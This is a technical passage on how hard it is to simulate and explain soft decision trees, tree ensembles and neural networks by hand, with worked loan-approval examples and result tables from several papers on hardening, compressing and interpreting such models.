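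Each gate in a POETREE model uses all the features, but Pace and colleagues can simplify the diagram by keeping only the largest weight at each gate, which leaves a readable threshold. Someone who follows these thresholds may take a different branch from the full model, so they need all the weights to check an actual output.

In *QDSP*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) only highlight the path. They studied 51 infants with very low birth weight who later either died or developed cerebral palsy, and used data available at hospital discharge to predict which outcome occurred. Their model contains soft trees of depth 3 with oblique splits. For one infant, the model correctly predicted cerebral palsy with a probability of 0.9997. The leaf with the highest path probability had only 0.170, compared with 0.125 for each of the eight leaves under an even split.

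The three gates on that path must therefore average about 0.55, barely better than a coin toss. A person who followed the path would see three close decisions and no reason for near-certainty. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the highlighted path is a "dominant splitting tendency", not a deterministic route.

The model passes the leaf probabilities and the original features to a neural network, then averages the results from four such combinations of tree and network. The leaves have no fixed predictions that a person could look up, so even averaging all eight would not reproduce the output. When Wang and colleagues slightly increased each leaf's probability in turn, some leaves with little weight affected the prediction more than leaves with a lot of weight, so the most probable path isn't necessarily the one that matters most.

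### What hardening costs

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* describes bird-recognition trees, called ProtoTrees, that lose almost no accuracy when hardened. Each gate measures how closely some part of a photograph resembles a stored image patch, such as a red chest or a black wing. The trees have a depth of 9 and distinguish 200 species. The table shows their accuracy, averaged over five training runs, and how often each hardened version predicts the same species as the soft tree.

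| Reading | Accuracy | Agreement with the soft tree |
|---|---|---|
| All leaves | 82.20% | – |
| Top leaf | 82.19% | 99.9% |
| Greedy | 82.07% | 98.7% |

The greedy version predicts a different species from the soft tree on about 13 in every 1,000 photographs, but accuracy falls by only 0.13 points because some of those changes correct a mistake. The loss is probably so small partly because of the leaves. After training, most leaves either strongly favoured one species or gave all species nearly equal probabilities, and the researchers removed the second kind. Agreement only requires both versions to rank the same species first, so it doesn't measure whether their probabilities match.

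A prediction takes 8.3 gates on average and never more than nine. A person can work through them by hand only if they already have the gate values, although the paper describes the result as fully simulatable. To calculate a gate value, a large neural network first turns the photograph into a grid of 49 patches with 256 numbers each. The model then compares every patch with the stored one, which alone takes 12,544 subtractions and as many squarings. A person could instead judge by eye whether the bird's chest is red, but the researchers found that people's sense of similarity can differ from the model's.

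Hardening can be much more damaging when a tree controls something over many steps. Marton calls the difference between the trained policy and the one finally used "information loss". The next table gives average rewards for five control tasks, as reported in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*. Higher is better, so −77 beats −205. The last column is for SYMPOL, which trains a hard tree from the start.

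| Task | Soft tree | Hardened soft tree | SYMPOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 128 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −77 | −205 | −80 |
| LunarLander | −124 | −221 | −57 |
| MountainCar (continuous) | −4 | −10 | 94 |
| Pendulum | −310 | −1,343 | −323 |

In CartPole, the soft tree kept the pole upright for all 500 steps, but the hardened version kept it up for only 128 on average. With a different training algorithm, hardening the tree cut the reward from 500 to 11. The losses varied more on a set of grid-world games, where the reward dropped from 0.839 to 0.262 in one game but only from 0.954 to 0.932 in another.

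Marton also compares the reward during validation, before hardening, with the reward of the final policy, using Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the results. Values above 0.8 count as large. The value was 3.126 for the hardened trees, compared with 0.040 for soft trees left as they were.

The hardened trees are very easy to simulate. With redundant branches removed, they have 16.5 nodes on average, including leaves. For MountainCar they have three, a single test and two leaves. A person could work out the action in seconds, but the soft tree might have produced a different one.

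These policies probably lose more performance than the bird classifier partly because their mistakes accumulate. Misclassifying one photograph doesn't affect the next, but a wrong push in CartPole changes the position from which the policy has to recover.

In these experiments, hardening replaced the many paths with one and also reduced each gate from a weighted sum to a single feature. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) does the same, keeping only the feature with the largest weight at each node. At the root of the soft CartPole tree described earlier, that feature is the cart's position. For a position of 0.5, a velocity of 2, an angle of −0.1 and an angular velocity of −1, the full weighted sum is −0.38, but position and the bias alone give 0.42, which sends the input down the other branch. Marton's figures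 don't show how much of the loss comes from cutting features and how much from following one path.

Moayyedi and Yang provide a cleaner comparison, because they keep the full weighted sums when they harden a tree. On their artificial data, following a single path and using the most likely class at its leaf reduced the soft tree's accuracy from 90.35% to 83.10%.

### Sharpening the gates during training

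The simplest way to lose less in the conversion is to lower the temperature, so that the soft tree already behaves almost like a hard one. But Moayyedi and Yang found that keeping the temperature low throughout training gives a poor tree, because the gates are too steep for gradient descent to work well.

Their solution is annealing, which starts with a high temperature and lowers it gradually. They multiply the temperature by the same factor at each stage, so a schedule from 1 to 0.01 reaches 0.1 halfway through. They tested several temperatures and schedules:

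| Temperature during training | Soft tree | Hardened tree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46.90% | 27.05% |
| 1 | 90.35% | 83.10% |
| 0.01 | 77.55% | 76.05% |
| From 100 to 0.01 | 80.70% | 80.65% |
| From 1 to 0.01 | 91.85% | 91.80% |

A small accuracy gap between the soft and hardened trees doesn't by itself mean that the hardened tree is accurate. The tree trained at 0.01 throughout loses only 1.5 points when hardened, but it starts from a much lower accuracy. Annealing from 1 to 0.01 gives the best soft tree, which loses almost no accuracy when hardened.

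With the hardened tree, a person working by hand computes at most six weighted sums of two features. That takes at most 12 multiplications and no exponentials, compared with 378 multiplications and 63 exponentials for the soft tree.

Hardening also makes it possible to remove parts of the tree. If one node sends an input to a branch only when *x*₁ + *x*₂ is above 5, and a later node on that branch tests whether the sum is at most 0, no input can take the "yes" branch. Moayyedi and Yang detect such contradictions automatically and delete the unreachable nodes. They also merge neighbouring leaves with the same class. In a soft tree with logistic gates, the deleted leaves would still receive a little weight, so removing them would change the output.

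*Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) gradually reduces the number of leaves each input reaches from several, such as four, to one, instead of relying on temperature alone. Once each input reaches only one leaf, the gates can't learn any further, so the method freezes them and adjusts only the prediction formulas at the leaves, which can then adapt to being used alone. To work out a prediction, a person has to follow one path of weighted sums and calculate the formula at its end.

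### Gates that reach exactly zero

Unlike logistic gates, the polynomial gates that Ibrahim and colleagues consider can give a branch exactly zero weight. One of them, known as smooth-step, uses the following formula when *x*, the distance from the boundary, is between −θ and θ:

$$S(x) = -\frac{x^3}{4\theta^3} + \frac{3x}{4\theta} + \frac{1}{2}$$

The gate is 0 when its input is below −θ and 1 when it is above θ. Suppose every gate in the loan tree uses this function with θ = 10. An applicant with an income of 55 and a debt of 8 is 15 above the income threshold of 40 and 12 below the debt threshold of 20. Both distances exceed 10, so all of the applicant's weight goes to leaf C and the prediction is exactly 0.10. With logistic gates and a temperature of 4, every leaf contributes and the prediction is 0.129.

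For this applicant, following one path gives exactly the soft tree's prediction, without hardening any gates. The person can confirm this during the calculation by checking at each gate whether the other branch has any weight. An applicant with an income of 42 is too close to the threshold, so both branches contribute to the prediction.

### Training with hard decisions

SYMPOL avoids the conversion by using a hard tree throughout training. Gradient descent can't adjust hard thresholds directly, so SYMPOL uses a straight-through operator. With this operator, the tree rounds each gate to 0 or 1 when it makes a prediction, but the training algorithm computes parameter updates using the slope of the logistic function, as if there had been no rounding.

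In the loan example, an income of 42 gives a logistic gate value of 0.622, which rounds to 1, so the applicant goes entirely down the high-income branch. The unrounded gate still has a slope of about 0.06 per unit of income, which training can use to move the threshold. SYMPOL chooses the feature at each node in a similar way. Each node uses only one feature for the prediction, but training can adjust the scores of all the features.

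The slope is calculated from a smoother function than the one that makes the predictions, so it is only an approximate guide. Training can also be unstable, because a change near the root may send many inputs to different leaves. Marton's method counters this by collecting more experience between updates as training goes on.

SYMPOL's final policy is the same tree that training optimised, so its validation and test rewards are close (Cohen's *d* of −0.019). SYMPOL matches or beats the soft trees on three of the five control tasks and comes close on the other two. But it doesn't always match a neural network. On LunarLander, a network scored 241 and SYMPOL scored −57.

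The SYMPOL trees have 50.5 nodes on average and a maximum depth of seven. A person needs at most seven comparisons to work out an action, instead of the hundreds of multiplications that the soft CartPole tree of the same depth requires.

### Simplifying the gates while keeping every path

Yang (2026), in *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, leaves the tree soft and tries to make each gate depend on fewer features. The training method adds a penalty when a gate's weights are spread evenly. To measure the spread, it divides the size of each weight by the total size of all the weights at that gate, which gives each feature a share ρ. The effective number of features is

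$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j \rho_j^2}$$

Two equal weights give a value of 2. If one feature has a share of 0.9 and another has 0.1, the value is 1.22, because the gate depends mostly on the first.

On a dataset of wines with 13 features, the penalty reduced the average number of effective features per gate from 8.94 to 1.54. Accuracy fell from 100% to 93.9%, or about two more mistakes on a test set of 36 wines. On images of handwritten digits with 64 pixels, the average fell from 45.28 to 9.06, and accuracy rose from 92.3% to 94.6%. Two standard penalties on the size of the weights gave slightly higher accuracy, 94.9% and 96.0%, so the gain doesn't depend on concentrating the features.

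The averages in the digit result also hide large differences between gates. On average, a gate's most important pixel had a share of 0.695. A gate with that share can have at most about 2.1 effective features, but the average was 9.06, so some gates still depend on many pixels.

A person can see more easily what a concentrated gate responds to, but calculating its exact value takes as long as before. The small weights are only close to zero, so each wine gate still needs 13 multiplications. The tree also still uses every path, so a prediction takes seven gates and eight leaves for the wines, and 63 gates and 64 leaves for the digits.

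Dropping the small weights would shorten the sums, but it would also create a different model, and someone would have to compare its predictions with the original's. Yang sees avoiding this conversion as an advantage, because people inspect the same tree that makes the predictions. Yang also suggests using a concentrated tree as the starting point for a simpler one with a single feature per gate. Hardening a concentrated tree might lose less than hardening did in Marton's experiments, since each gate would have less weight to discard, but Yang leaves this for future work.

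## Ensembles: averaging many trees, and learned weights on leaves

A soft tree takes a long time to work through because every leaf contributes to the output. In an ensemble of hard trees, the applicant follows only one path of a few comparisons per tree, but there may be hundreds of trees.

### Voting, averaging and adding

A random forest is an ensemble of trees that differ because each one learns from a random selection of the training cases and features. In Leo Breiman's original version, published in 2001, each tree votes for one class and the forest predicts the class with the most votes. Other versions average the trees' probabilities.

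Voting and averaging can lead to different decisions. Suppose three trees give an applicant default probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.90, and the lender refuses anyone above 0.25. Two of the three trees vote to approve, so the applicant gets the loan under majority voting. The average probability is 0.40, so the lender refuses the loan if it uses averaging.

Some ensembles also give their trees unequal votes. Emine, Forel and colleagues (2024), in *Free Lunch in the Forest*, cover all these versions with one formula. Tree *m* has a weight α*ₘ* and gives each class *c* a score *hₘ*, and the ensemble picks the class with the highest total:

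$$\text{class} = \arg\max_c \sum_m \alpha_m\, h_m^{(c)}(x)$$

In a plain vote, every weight is 1, and each tree gives a score of 1 to its chosen class and 0 to the rest. If the three trees above instead have weights of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5, the two approvals total 1.3, and the single refusal wins with 1.5.

AdaBoost, an early form of boosting, typically gives trees unequal votes. Boosting builds trees one after another, training each new tree to reduce the errors of the earlier ones. In gradient boosting, a later form, the leaves hold corrections that the model adds to a running score. Suppose the score starts at −1.0 and three trees contribute 0.4, −0.5 and −0.1. The total is −1.2, which the logistic function turns into a default probability of 0.23. The first tree's 0.4 only raises the score and isn't itself a probability.

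### Four thousand easy steps

A forest of 500 trees, each with a depth of 8, takes up to 4,000 comparisons per prediction. At five seconds each, the comparisons take about five and a half hours, and the person still has to add up the results. No step is harder than reading one node of the loan tree. Four of these trees already require more than 100 operations, the number at which Slack and colleagues thought people may struggle.

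With two classes and 500 trees, a person counting votes can stop once 251 trees agree. In the best case, this takes 2,008 comparisons, or about two hours and 47 minutes. If the model averages the trees' probabilities instead, the person has to work through all 500, because every tree affects the exact probability.

If the person needs only the lender's decision, they may also be able to stop early with an average. The lender refuses if the average is above 0.25, which means a total above 125. Once the running total passes 125, refusal is certain, whatever the remaining trees predict. To confirm an approval, the person must show that the remaining trees can't push the total past 125. If leaf values can be as high as 1, that requires working through at least 375 trees.

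Mistakes are almost certain over so many steps, but most matter little. Someone who gets 99% of comparisons right makes about 40 errors in 4,000. Each error affects only one tree, and one tree can change the average by at most 0.002, so 40 errors shift it by at most 0.08 and usually by much less.

Reading the whole model would take even longer. According to *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025), a boosted ensemble of 500 trees with a depth of 7 typically has around 100,000 nodes. At five seconds per node, reading them all would take almost six days without a break. A single prediction uses at most 3,500 comparisons, so most of the nodes go unused, as in a single large tree.

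### Why no single path explains the output

The path to the leaf fully explains a single tree's output, but in a forest each path explains only one vote. If 300 trees vote to refuse an applicant and 200 vote to approve, the applicant has met the conditions of 300 rules for refusal and 200 rules for approval. The lender could delete any one tree without changing the decision, so no single path determines it.

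An exact rule exists, but it may be very narrow. Each path limits some features to certain ranges, and anyone who falls within all of these ranges reaches the same leaves in every tree. Suppose one path requires an income above 40 and a debt of at most 20, a second an income of at most 45 and a debt of at most 19, and a third an income above 41.5 and a debt above 16. All three hold only for incomes above 41.5 and up to 45, and debts above 16 and up to 19. With 500 trees, the ranges may be so tight that only the applicant falls within them. The rule is still correct, but the applicant can learn almost nothing from it about what would have to change.

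The number of these small regions can be enormous. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, divide each feature's range at every threshold the ensemble uses for it. The ensemble's decision is constant within each cell. Ten features with nine thresholds each produce ten billion cells.

The parts of a forest can be clear, since anyone can explain a test such as "debt above 20". By the definitions in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a forest with meaningful features is decomposable. But a forest of 500 trees is not simulatable, because it is not self-contained enough for a person to reason about as a whole.

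### One learned weight per leaf

If one tree accounted for nearly all of a prediction, its path might be enough to explain the prediction. This can happen in GRANDE (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2023), an ensemble of hard trees with one feature per node. GRANDE trains the trees together by gradient descent, with the same straight-through operator as SYMPOL. Each leaf stores a prediction and a learned leaf weight, which affects how much its tree counts when a case reaches that leaf.

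To make a prediction, a person follows the case to one leaf in each tree and writes down that leaf's prediction *p* and weight *w*. Softmax turns the weights of the reached leaves into shares that add up to 1. The output is the average of the predictions, weighted by these shares:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \frac{e^{w_t}}{\sum_k e^{w_k}}\, p_t$$

Suppose an applicant reaches a leaf in the first tree with a prediction of 0.10 and a weight of 1, and a leaf in the second tree with a prediction of 0.80 and a weight of −1. Raising *e* to these weights gives 2.72 and 0.37, and dividing each by their sum gives shares of 0.88 and 0.12. The output is 0.88 × 0.10 + 0.12 × 0.80 = 0.18, compared with 0.45 for a plain average.

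If we add a third tree, in which the applicant reaches a leaf with a prediction of 0.90 and a weight of 2, the output rises to 0.69. The applicant still reaches the same leaf in the first tree, with the same weight, but that tree's share falls from 0.88 to 0.26. A lender with a cut-off of 0.25 would approve the applicant using two trees and refuse them using three.

A tree's share therefore depends on every other tree, so a person can't work it out from that tree alone. They can still compare two trees by the difference between their leaf weights. A leaf's path probability in a soft tree is easier to work out, since it depends only on the gates along its own path. In gradient boosting, a tree's contribution to the score doesn't depend on the other trees.

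Marton and colleagues could have used one learned weight per tree. Each tree would then have the same share in every case, so a person could calculate the shares once and reuse them. But this would push every tree to predict about equally well for all cases, whereas leaf weights let a tree specialise in the cases it predicts best.

To test this, Marton and colleagues compared the two kinds of weights on 19 datasets with two classes each. They used the macro F1 score, which is the average over both classes of a measure that penalises missed cases and false alarms. Leaf weights scored higher on 14 datasets, weights per tree scored higher on three, and the two were tied to three decimals on two.

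The paper summarises this as a normalised mean of 0.824 for leaf weights and 0.177 for weights per tree. These figures make the difference look much larger than it is. They match 14 and 3 wins out of 17, which suggests that the measure gives the better method 1 and the worse one 0 on each dataset, however close their scores are. The average F1 scores are 0.807 and 0.786. Almost half of that gap comes from one dataset, *madelon*, where the scores are 0.803 and 0.606. The median difference is only 0.005.

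### Whether the top tree explains a prediction

Marton and colleagues also argue that leaf weights make individual predictions easier to interpret. Their example is an ensemble of 1,024 trees trained on PhishingWebsites, a dataset of 11,055 websites, some of which try to trick visitors into giving away personal information. For one website with a prefix or suffix added to its domain name, a single tree of depth 2 accounts for 94% of the prediction. In this dataset, an added prefix or suffix always indicates phishing, and the tree contains that rule.

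Results from Anchors, the rule-finding method that Hase and Bansal also tested, support this reading. Anchors found the same single condition for GRANDE, but for the other models it needed longer rules, which were equally reliable and applied to fewer websites.

A simple tree can't replace the whole ensemble, though. On 2,211 test websites, an ordinary decision tree made 184 mistakes and GRANDE made 71.

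A tree can determine the class on its own only if its share is above one half, and a share of 94% is enough in many cases. Suppose the top tree gives a phishing probability of 0.95. It contributes 0.94 × 0.95 = 0.893, and the other 1,023 trees together add between 0 and 0.06. The output therefore lies between 0.893 and 0.953, so the person knows the class and has a close estimate of the probability. If the top tree's share were 40%, it would contribute 0.38, and the output could be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.98, which leaves the class uncertain.

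It is unclear how often a tree has such a large share. Marton and colleagues report how often each tree has the highest weight, which differs from how much of the prediction it accounts for. The table shows their averages for four datasets and for all 19.

| Dataset | Tests in the top tree | Cases that share the most common top tree | Number of different top trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 0.36 | 90.5% | 5.2 |
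| Amazon_employee_access | 0.24 | 88.2% | 2.8 |
| PhishingWebsites | 5.60 | 17.8% | 116.8 |
| nomao | 3.20 | 11.3% | 218.2 |
| All 19 datasets | 2.92 | 32.5% | 44.2 |

The tree with the most weight is, on average, small enough to read at a glance. In the 5% of cases where that top weight is highest, only about five different trees rank first. Marton and colleagues take this as a sign of "local experts", trees that specialise in cases with a simple rule.

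The top trees in the first two rows of the table may be too small to explain individual predictions. A top tree with an average of 0.24 tests usually has none, so it is a single leaf that gives everyone the same prediction. Someone who looked at it to find out why an employee got access to a system would learn nothing about that employee. Marton and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit depends on the dataset and that their findings on the weights need a fuller analysis. Marton later describes the weighting in the thesis as "allowing for a trade-off between performance and interpretability".

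Even in the phishing example, a person can't confirm the 94% without working through the other trees. If the leaves reached in those trees had equal weights, the top leaf's weight would have to be about 9.7 points higher than theirs. But a person who sees one high weight doesn't know whether another tree has a higher one. If each of the 1,024 trees takes two comparisons at five seconds each, plus an exponential and a multiplication at ten seconds each, one prediction takes about eight and a half hours.

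A precomputed table of *e* raised to each leaf weight would save the person almost three hours of calculating exponentials, but they would still have to go through every tree. The leaf weights therefore help someone understand a prediction once a computer has calculated the shares. However, they make the prediction slower to simulate than a plain average, which needs no exponentials or multiplications.

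### Questions that are hard to answer about ensembles

Even when a computer calculates the output, a person may want to know why the model produced it. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) study how hard it is for a computer to answer such questions. They use a definition from computer science, under which a model is interpretable if a computer can efficiently generate explanations of its decisions. They distinguish this from research on what people understand.

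In the table below, "easy" means the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that, under standard assumptions, no method can guarantee an answer that quickly for every model. "Few trees" means the number of trees is fixed, while their size may grow.

| Question about one prediction | One tree | Many trees | Few trees | One linear model | Few linear models |
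|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do these features guarantee the output, whatever the others are? | Easy | Hard | Easy | Easy | Hard from two |
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees it? | Hard | Hard | Hard | Easy | Hard from five |
| What is the smallest number of features whose values must change to alter it? | Easy | Hard | Easy | Easy | Hard from two |
| If these features stay fixed, how often does the output stay the same? | Easy | Hard | Easy | Hard | Hard |
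| What is each feature's Shapley value, its average contribution across combinations of the other features? | Easy | Hard | Easy | Hard | Hard |

Bassan and colleagues show that the second question, already hard for one tree, belongs to an even harder class of problems for many trees. The last two questions are hard for a single linear model only if its weights can be very large or precise, but they are hard for ensembles of many linear models even when the weights are small whole numbers.

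The first question shows why many trees are harder than one. Suppose a borrower wants to know whether their income alone guarantees a refusal. In one tree, a computer follows the income tests as usual and takes both branches at every other test. If all the leaves it reaches are labelled "refuse", the answer is yes. In a forest, each tree may have several reachable leaves, and the computer has to find out which combinations of leaves are possible and the result of the vote for each. With two reachable leaves in each of 500 trees, there are up to 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations.

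Smaller trees don't solve this problem, because the difficulty comes from combining them. Suppose an ensemble has 100 trees that each test three yes-or-no features and vote "yes" for just one combination of answers, plus 99 trees that always vote "yes". The majority vote is "yes" whenever at least one of the first 100 trees votes "yes". To find out whether the ensemble answers "yes" to everything, a computer has to check whether any input makes all 100 vote "no". This is a version of the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows a method that is always efficient.

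Reducing the number of trees does help. Three trees with eight leaves each have at most 512 combinations of leaves. A computer can discard the contradictory ones and look up the vote for each of the others. For a fixed number of trees *k* with up to *m* leaves each, there are at most *mᵏ* combinations, which counts as computationally easy because *k* doesn't change. Even so, five trees of depth 8 have about a trillion combinations. Bassan and colleagues recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. This also helps a person working by hand, who needs 40 comparisons for five trees of depth 8 but 1,000 for 500 trees of depth 2.

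Even two linear models can make an ensemble hard to interpret. Bassan and colleagues prove this by a reduction from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to a target. Let each feature be 1 if its number is selected and 0 if it isn't. One linear model outputs "yes" if the selected numbers add up to at least the target, and the other outputs "yes" if they add up to at most the target. If the ensemble requires a "yes" from both, it outputs "yes" only when the total equals the target. For the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 13 and a target of 16, it outputs "yes" when 3 and 13 are selected.

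The highest possible total is easy to find for one linear model, because the sign of each weight shows whether its feature should be 1 or 0. This shortcut doesn't work for two models that push in opposite directions. With 60 numbers, there are more than a billion billion selections, and no known method avoids a very long search in every case.

Yet anyone can simulate this ensemble in a few minutes. Given one selection from the 60 numbers, a person adds up the selected numbers and compares the total with the target. A computer can also easily calculate the output of any of Bassan and colleagues' ensembles, since it only runs each model once and counts the votes. Their results concern the difficulty of explaining a prediction, which requires reasoning about inputs that the model hasn't received, so a model can be easy to simulate by hand and still be hard to explain in their sense.

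The results also describe the worst case, and real ensembles can be more manageable. Emine and colleagues prove that finding the smallest equivalent version of an ensemble is hard in general, but their methods find much smaller equivalents for many real datasets.

### Removing trees

Emine and colleagues' method, FIPE, removes some trees and changes the weights of the rest so that the ensemble predicts the same class as before for every possible input. It first finds a smaller ensemble that agrees with the original on a limited set of inputs, then searches for any input on which the two predict different classes. It adds that input to the set and repeats both steps until no such input exists.

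Across 11 datasets, AdaBoost ensembles of 1,000 trees shrank to 79 trees on average. Each tree had just one test, so a person could do all the comparisons in under seven minutes instead of almost an hour and a half. They would also have to add up the weights.

Forests of deeper trees shrink less. Starting with 200 trees, Emine and colleagues needed to keep only about 20% of them at a depth of 1, but 59% at a depth of 3. Working through the smaller depth-3 forest by hand still takes about 350 comparisons, or half an hour.

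The smaller ensemble predicts the same classes as the original but not the same scores. A borrower who wants to check a default probability of 0.31, and not just the refusal, still needs the full model. The weights can also change a lot. In one ensemble trained on credit data from FICO, the weight of a tree rose from about 30 to 1,300. Both versions make identical decisions, so a tree's weight in either one is a poor measure of its importance.

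Removing more trees means giving up exact agreement with the original ensemble. *PACE* (Akkerman, Guyard and colleagues, 2026) first generates new trees that might replace several old ones, then removes as many trees as possible. The user can choose to require agreement only on plausible inputs where the original ensemble is fairly confident. With this weaker requirement, forests of 25 to 100 depth-2 trees shrank to between one and six trees on 11 datasets. A person could work through six of these trees in about a minute.

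An ensemble can shrink much further if it only has to match the original's high-confidence predictions. In a test on the FICO data, a forest of 100 trees shrank to 58 when the new ensemble had to agree with it everywhere, and to three when it could differ on low-confidence cases. Akkerman and colleagues argue that exact agreement on such cases may only preserve an arbitrary choice, because equally accurate models often disagree about them. That is reasonable for a lender choosing a new model. It is less helpful to a borrower who wants to check a past decision, because the small ensemble may differ from the original on the borderline cases that people are likely to dispute.

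A compressed version of a very large ensemble may still be too long to read. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* reports compressing boosted ensembles by a median factor of 190 with little loss of accuracy. The compressed models still contain hundreds of rules, and the paper doesn't present them as interpretable.

### Turning a forest into one tree

Vidal and colleagues replace the forest with a single hard tree that makes the same decision for every input. They call it a born-again tree, after earlier work by Breiman and Nong Shang. A person can then follow one path to the forest's decision and read that path as an if-then rule.

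A single tree can reproduce a majority vote among three one-test trees. Suppose the first tree votes to approve an applicant if income is above 40, the second if debt is at most 20, and the third if savings are above 5. The single tree tests income and then debt. If the two results agree, the majority is settled after two comparisons. Otherwise, the tree also tests savings. It has six leaves, the same as the three small trees combined.

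The single tree needs branches for every way the vote can go, so it can become very large. With 21 such trees, each testing a different feature, the forest has 42 leaves and the smallest equivalent tree has 705,432. A prediction from that single tree still takes at most 21 comparisons. Vidal and colleagues prove that the smallest equivalent tree is never deeper than the sum of the depths of the trees it replaces.

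They tested their method on forests of ten trees with a depth of 3, which take up to 30 comparisons per prediction. The table gives averages for three datasets and for all six, from the version of the method that makes the tree as shallow as possible. The last column shows what remains after they remove branches that no training case reaches.

| Dataset | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the single tree | Depth of the single tree | Leaves after removing unused branches |
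|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-Cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 12.5 | 36 |
| FICO | 47 | 71 | 8.6 | 16 |
| HTRU2 | 43 | 20 | 6.0 | 13 |
| All six datasets | 51 | 567 | 9.3 | 33 |

On average, the single tree has 11 times as many leaves as the forest, but its longest path takes about nine comparisons instead of 30. This makes a prediction shorter to calculate but the whole model harder to take in. On HTRU2, however, the single tree has both fewer leaves and a shorter calculation than the forest. If the method minimises leaves instead of depth, the average tree has 227 leaves and a depth of 11.8.

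Finding the smallest equivalent tree is also hard. In tests by Vidal and colleagues, which used forests of at most 20 trees, the computing time grew exponentially with the number of features. For a forest of 500 trees of depth 8, the equivalent tree is guaranteed to be no more than 4,000 levels deep, which is the same number of comparisons as in the forest.

Removing the unused branches makes the single tree small enough to read, with 33 leaves and a depth of 7.4 on average. Its accuracy is 80.3%, compared with 80.4% for the forest. But the smaller tree is no longer equivalent to the forest, because a new applicant may have a combination of features that no past applicant had. Before using the tree to check a disputed decision, a person has to run the forest on a computer and confirm that both models give the same answer.

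## Neural networks and tree-network hybrids

A person working out a forest's prediction by hand skips most of its nodes, because each tree needs only one path. In a standard neural network, every input goes through every unit, so a prediction uses nearly all the parameters.

### Counting the arithmetic layer by layer

Suppose a fully connected network, in which each unit receives every output of the layer before it, has five inputs, three hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit takes five multiplications and five additions (four to combine the products and one for the bias), so the three units take 15 of each, plus three checks for negative totals. The output unit takes three more multiplications and three additions, followed by the logistic function.

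The next table adds two larger networks with the same inputs and output. The times assume ten seconds per multiplication and ignore everything else.

| Hidden layers | Parameters | Multiplications | Additions | Time for the multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 3 units | 22 | 18 | 18 | 3 minutes |
| One of 100 units | 701 | 600 | 600 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Two of 100 units | 10,801 | 10,600 | 10,600 | 29 hours |

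Most of the arithmetic in the last network is between the two hidden layers, where each of 100 units has 100 inputs. Even the smallest network is harder to simulate than it looks. Participants in Slack and colleagues' study did only slightly better than guessing with networks of about that size.

A balanced hard tree of depth 8 stores 766 numbers, about as many as the middle network. Each of its 255 internal nodes has a feature and a threshold, and each of its 256 leaves has a value. One prediction takes eight comparisons and uses 17 of those numbers. Doubling the number of leaves adds only one comparison. In a fully connected network, the number of multiplications per prediction grows with the size of the model, so doubling the hidden layer doubles them.

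In some networks, a prediction takes even more arithmetic than the network's size suggests, because the same parameters are used several times. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks from the nonprofit research group ARC, includes one with 432 parameters that finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence of ten. It reads one number at a time and updates 16 hidden units with the same weights at each step. The first step takes 16 multiplications because the hidden units start at zero. Each of the other nine takes 272, and the output takes 160, for a total of 2,624.

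### Units that output zero

When ReLU sets a unit's output to zero, a person can skip every multiplication that uses it. If half the units in each hidden layer of the largest network in the table output zero, the number of multiplications falls from 10,600 to 5,550.

Skipping a unit with a negative total saves less work than skipping a branch of a tree. The person has to calculate the total before they know it is negative, so the first layer always takes all 500 multiplications. In a hard tree, one comparison rules out half the remaining leaves without any work on them.

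Once a person knows which hidden units are at zero, the rest of the network is a single weighted sum of the inputs. Three hidden units have at most eight combinations of zero and nonzero, so someone could prepare a weighted sum for each in advance. But finding the right sum takes 15 multiplications and using it takes five, for a total of 20, compared with 18 in the original calculation. With 100 hidden units, the shortcut takes 505 multiplications instead of 600, but the list of prepared sums could have about 79 million entries.

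### A language model with a billion parameters

For each weight in a layer, the person does two operations, multiplying the weight by an input and adding the product to a running total. A bias needs only an addition, but large networks have few biases compared with weights. The smallest network in the table takes 1.6 operations per parameter, and the largest takes 1.96.

A language model with a billion parameters needs about two billion operations, two per parameter, to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. A person doing one operation per second without stopping would take about 63 years. Someone who got 99% of the operations right would make about 20 million mistakes. With a balanced hard tree of a billion leaves, a person could work out a prediction in 30 comparisons.

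The estimate is rough. It leaves out some of the arithmetic for attention, the step in which a language model draws on earlier tokens, and this arithmetic grows with the length of the text. But mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model used a tenth of its billion parameters, one token would still take more than six years to compute by hand.

### Deep neural decision trees

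Hybrid models have leaves like a tree but calculate them with network operations, so that gradient descent can train all the parameters together. The deep neural decision trees of Yang, Garcia Morillo and Hospedales (2018) first divide each feature's range into bins at learned cut points. The division is soft, so a value near a cut point belongs partly to the bins on both sides.

With one cut point β, a feature *x* gets a score of *x* for the lower bin and 2*x* − β for the upper one. The model divides both scores by a temperature and applies softmax. For an income of 42, a cut point of 40 and a temperature of 4, the scores are 42 and 44, so the shares are 0.378 and 0.622, the same as in the soft loan tree.

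The model then multiplies the shares of different features together in every combination. A debt of 18 with a cut point of 20 has shares of 0.622 and 0.378, so there are four leaves:

| | Debt 20 or less (0.622) | Debt above 20 (0.378) |
|---|---|---|
| **Income 40 or less (0.378)** | 0.235 | 0.143 |
| **Income above 40 (0.622)** | 0.387 | 0.235 |

A linear classifier at the leaves produces the prediction. A person has to work out only one soft division per feature, rather than one gate per node as in an ordinary soft tree. But with one cut point per feature, the number of leaves doubles with each added feature, even if most combinations are useless. Ten features give 1,024 leaves, and 20 give more than a million. With two cut points per feature, ten features give 59,049.

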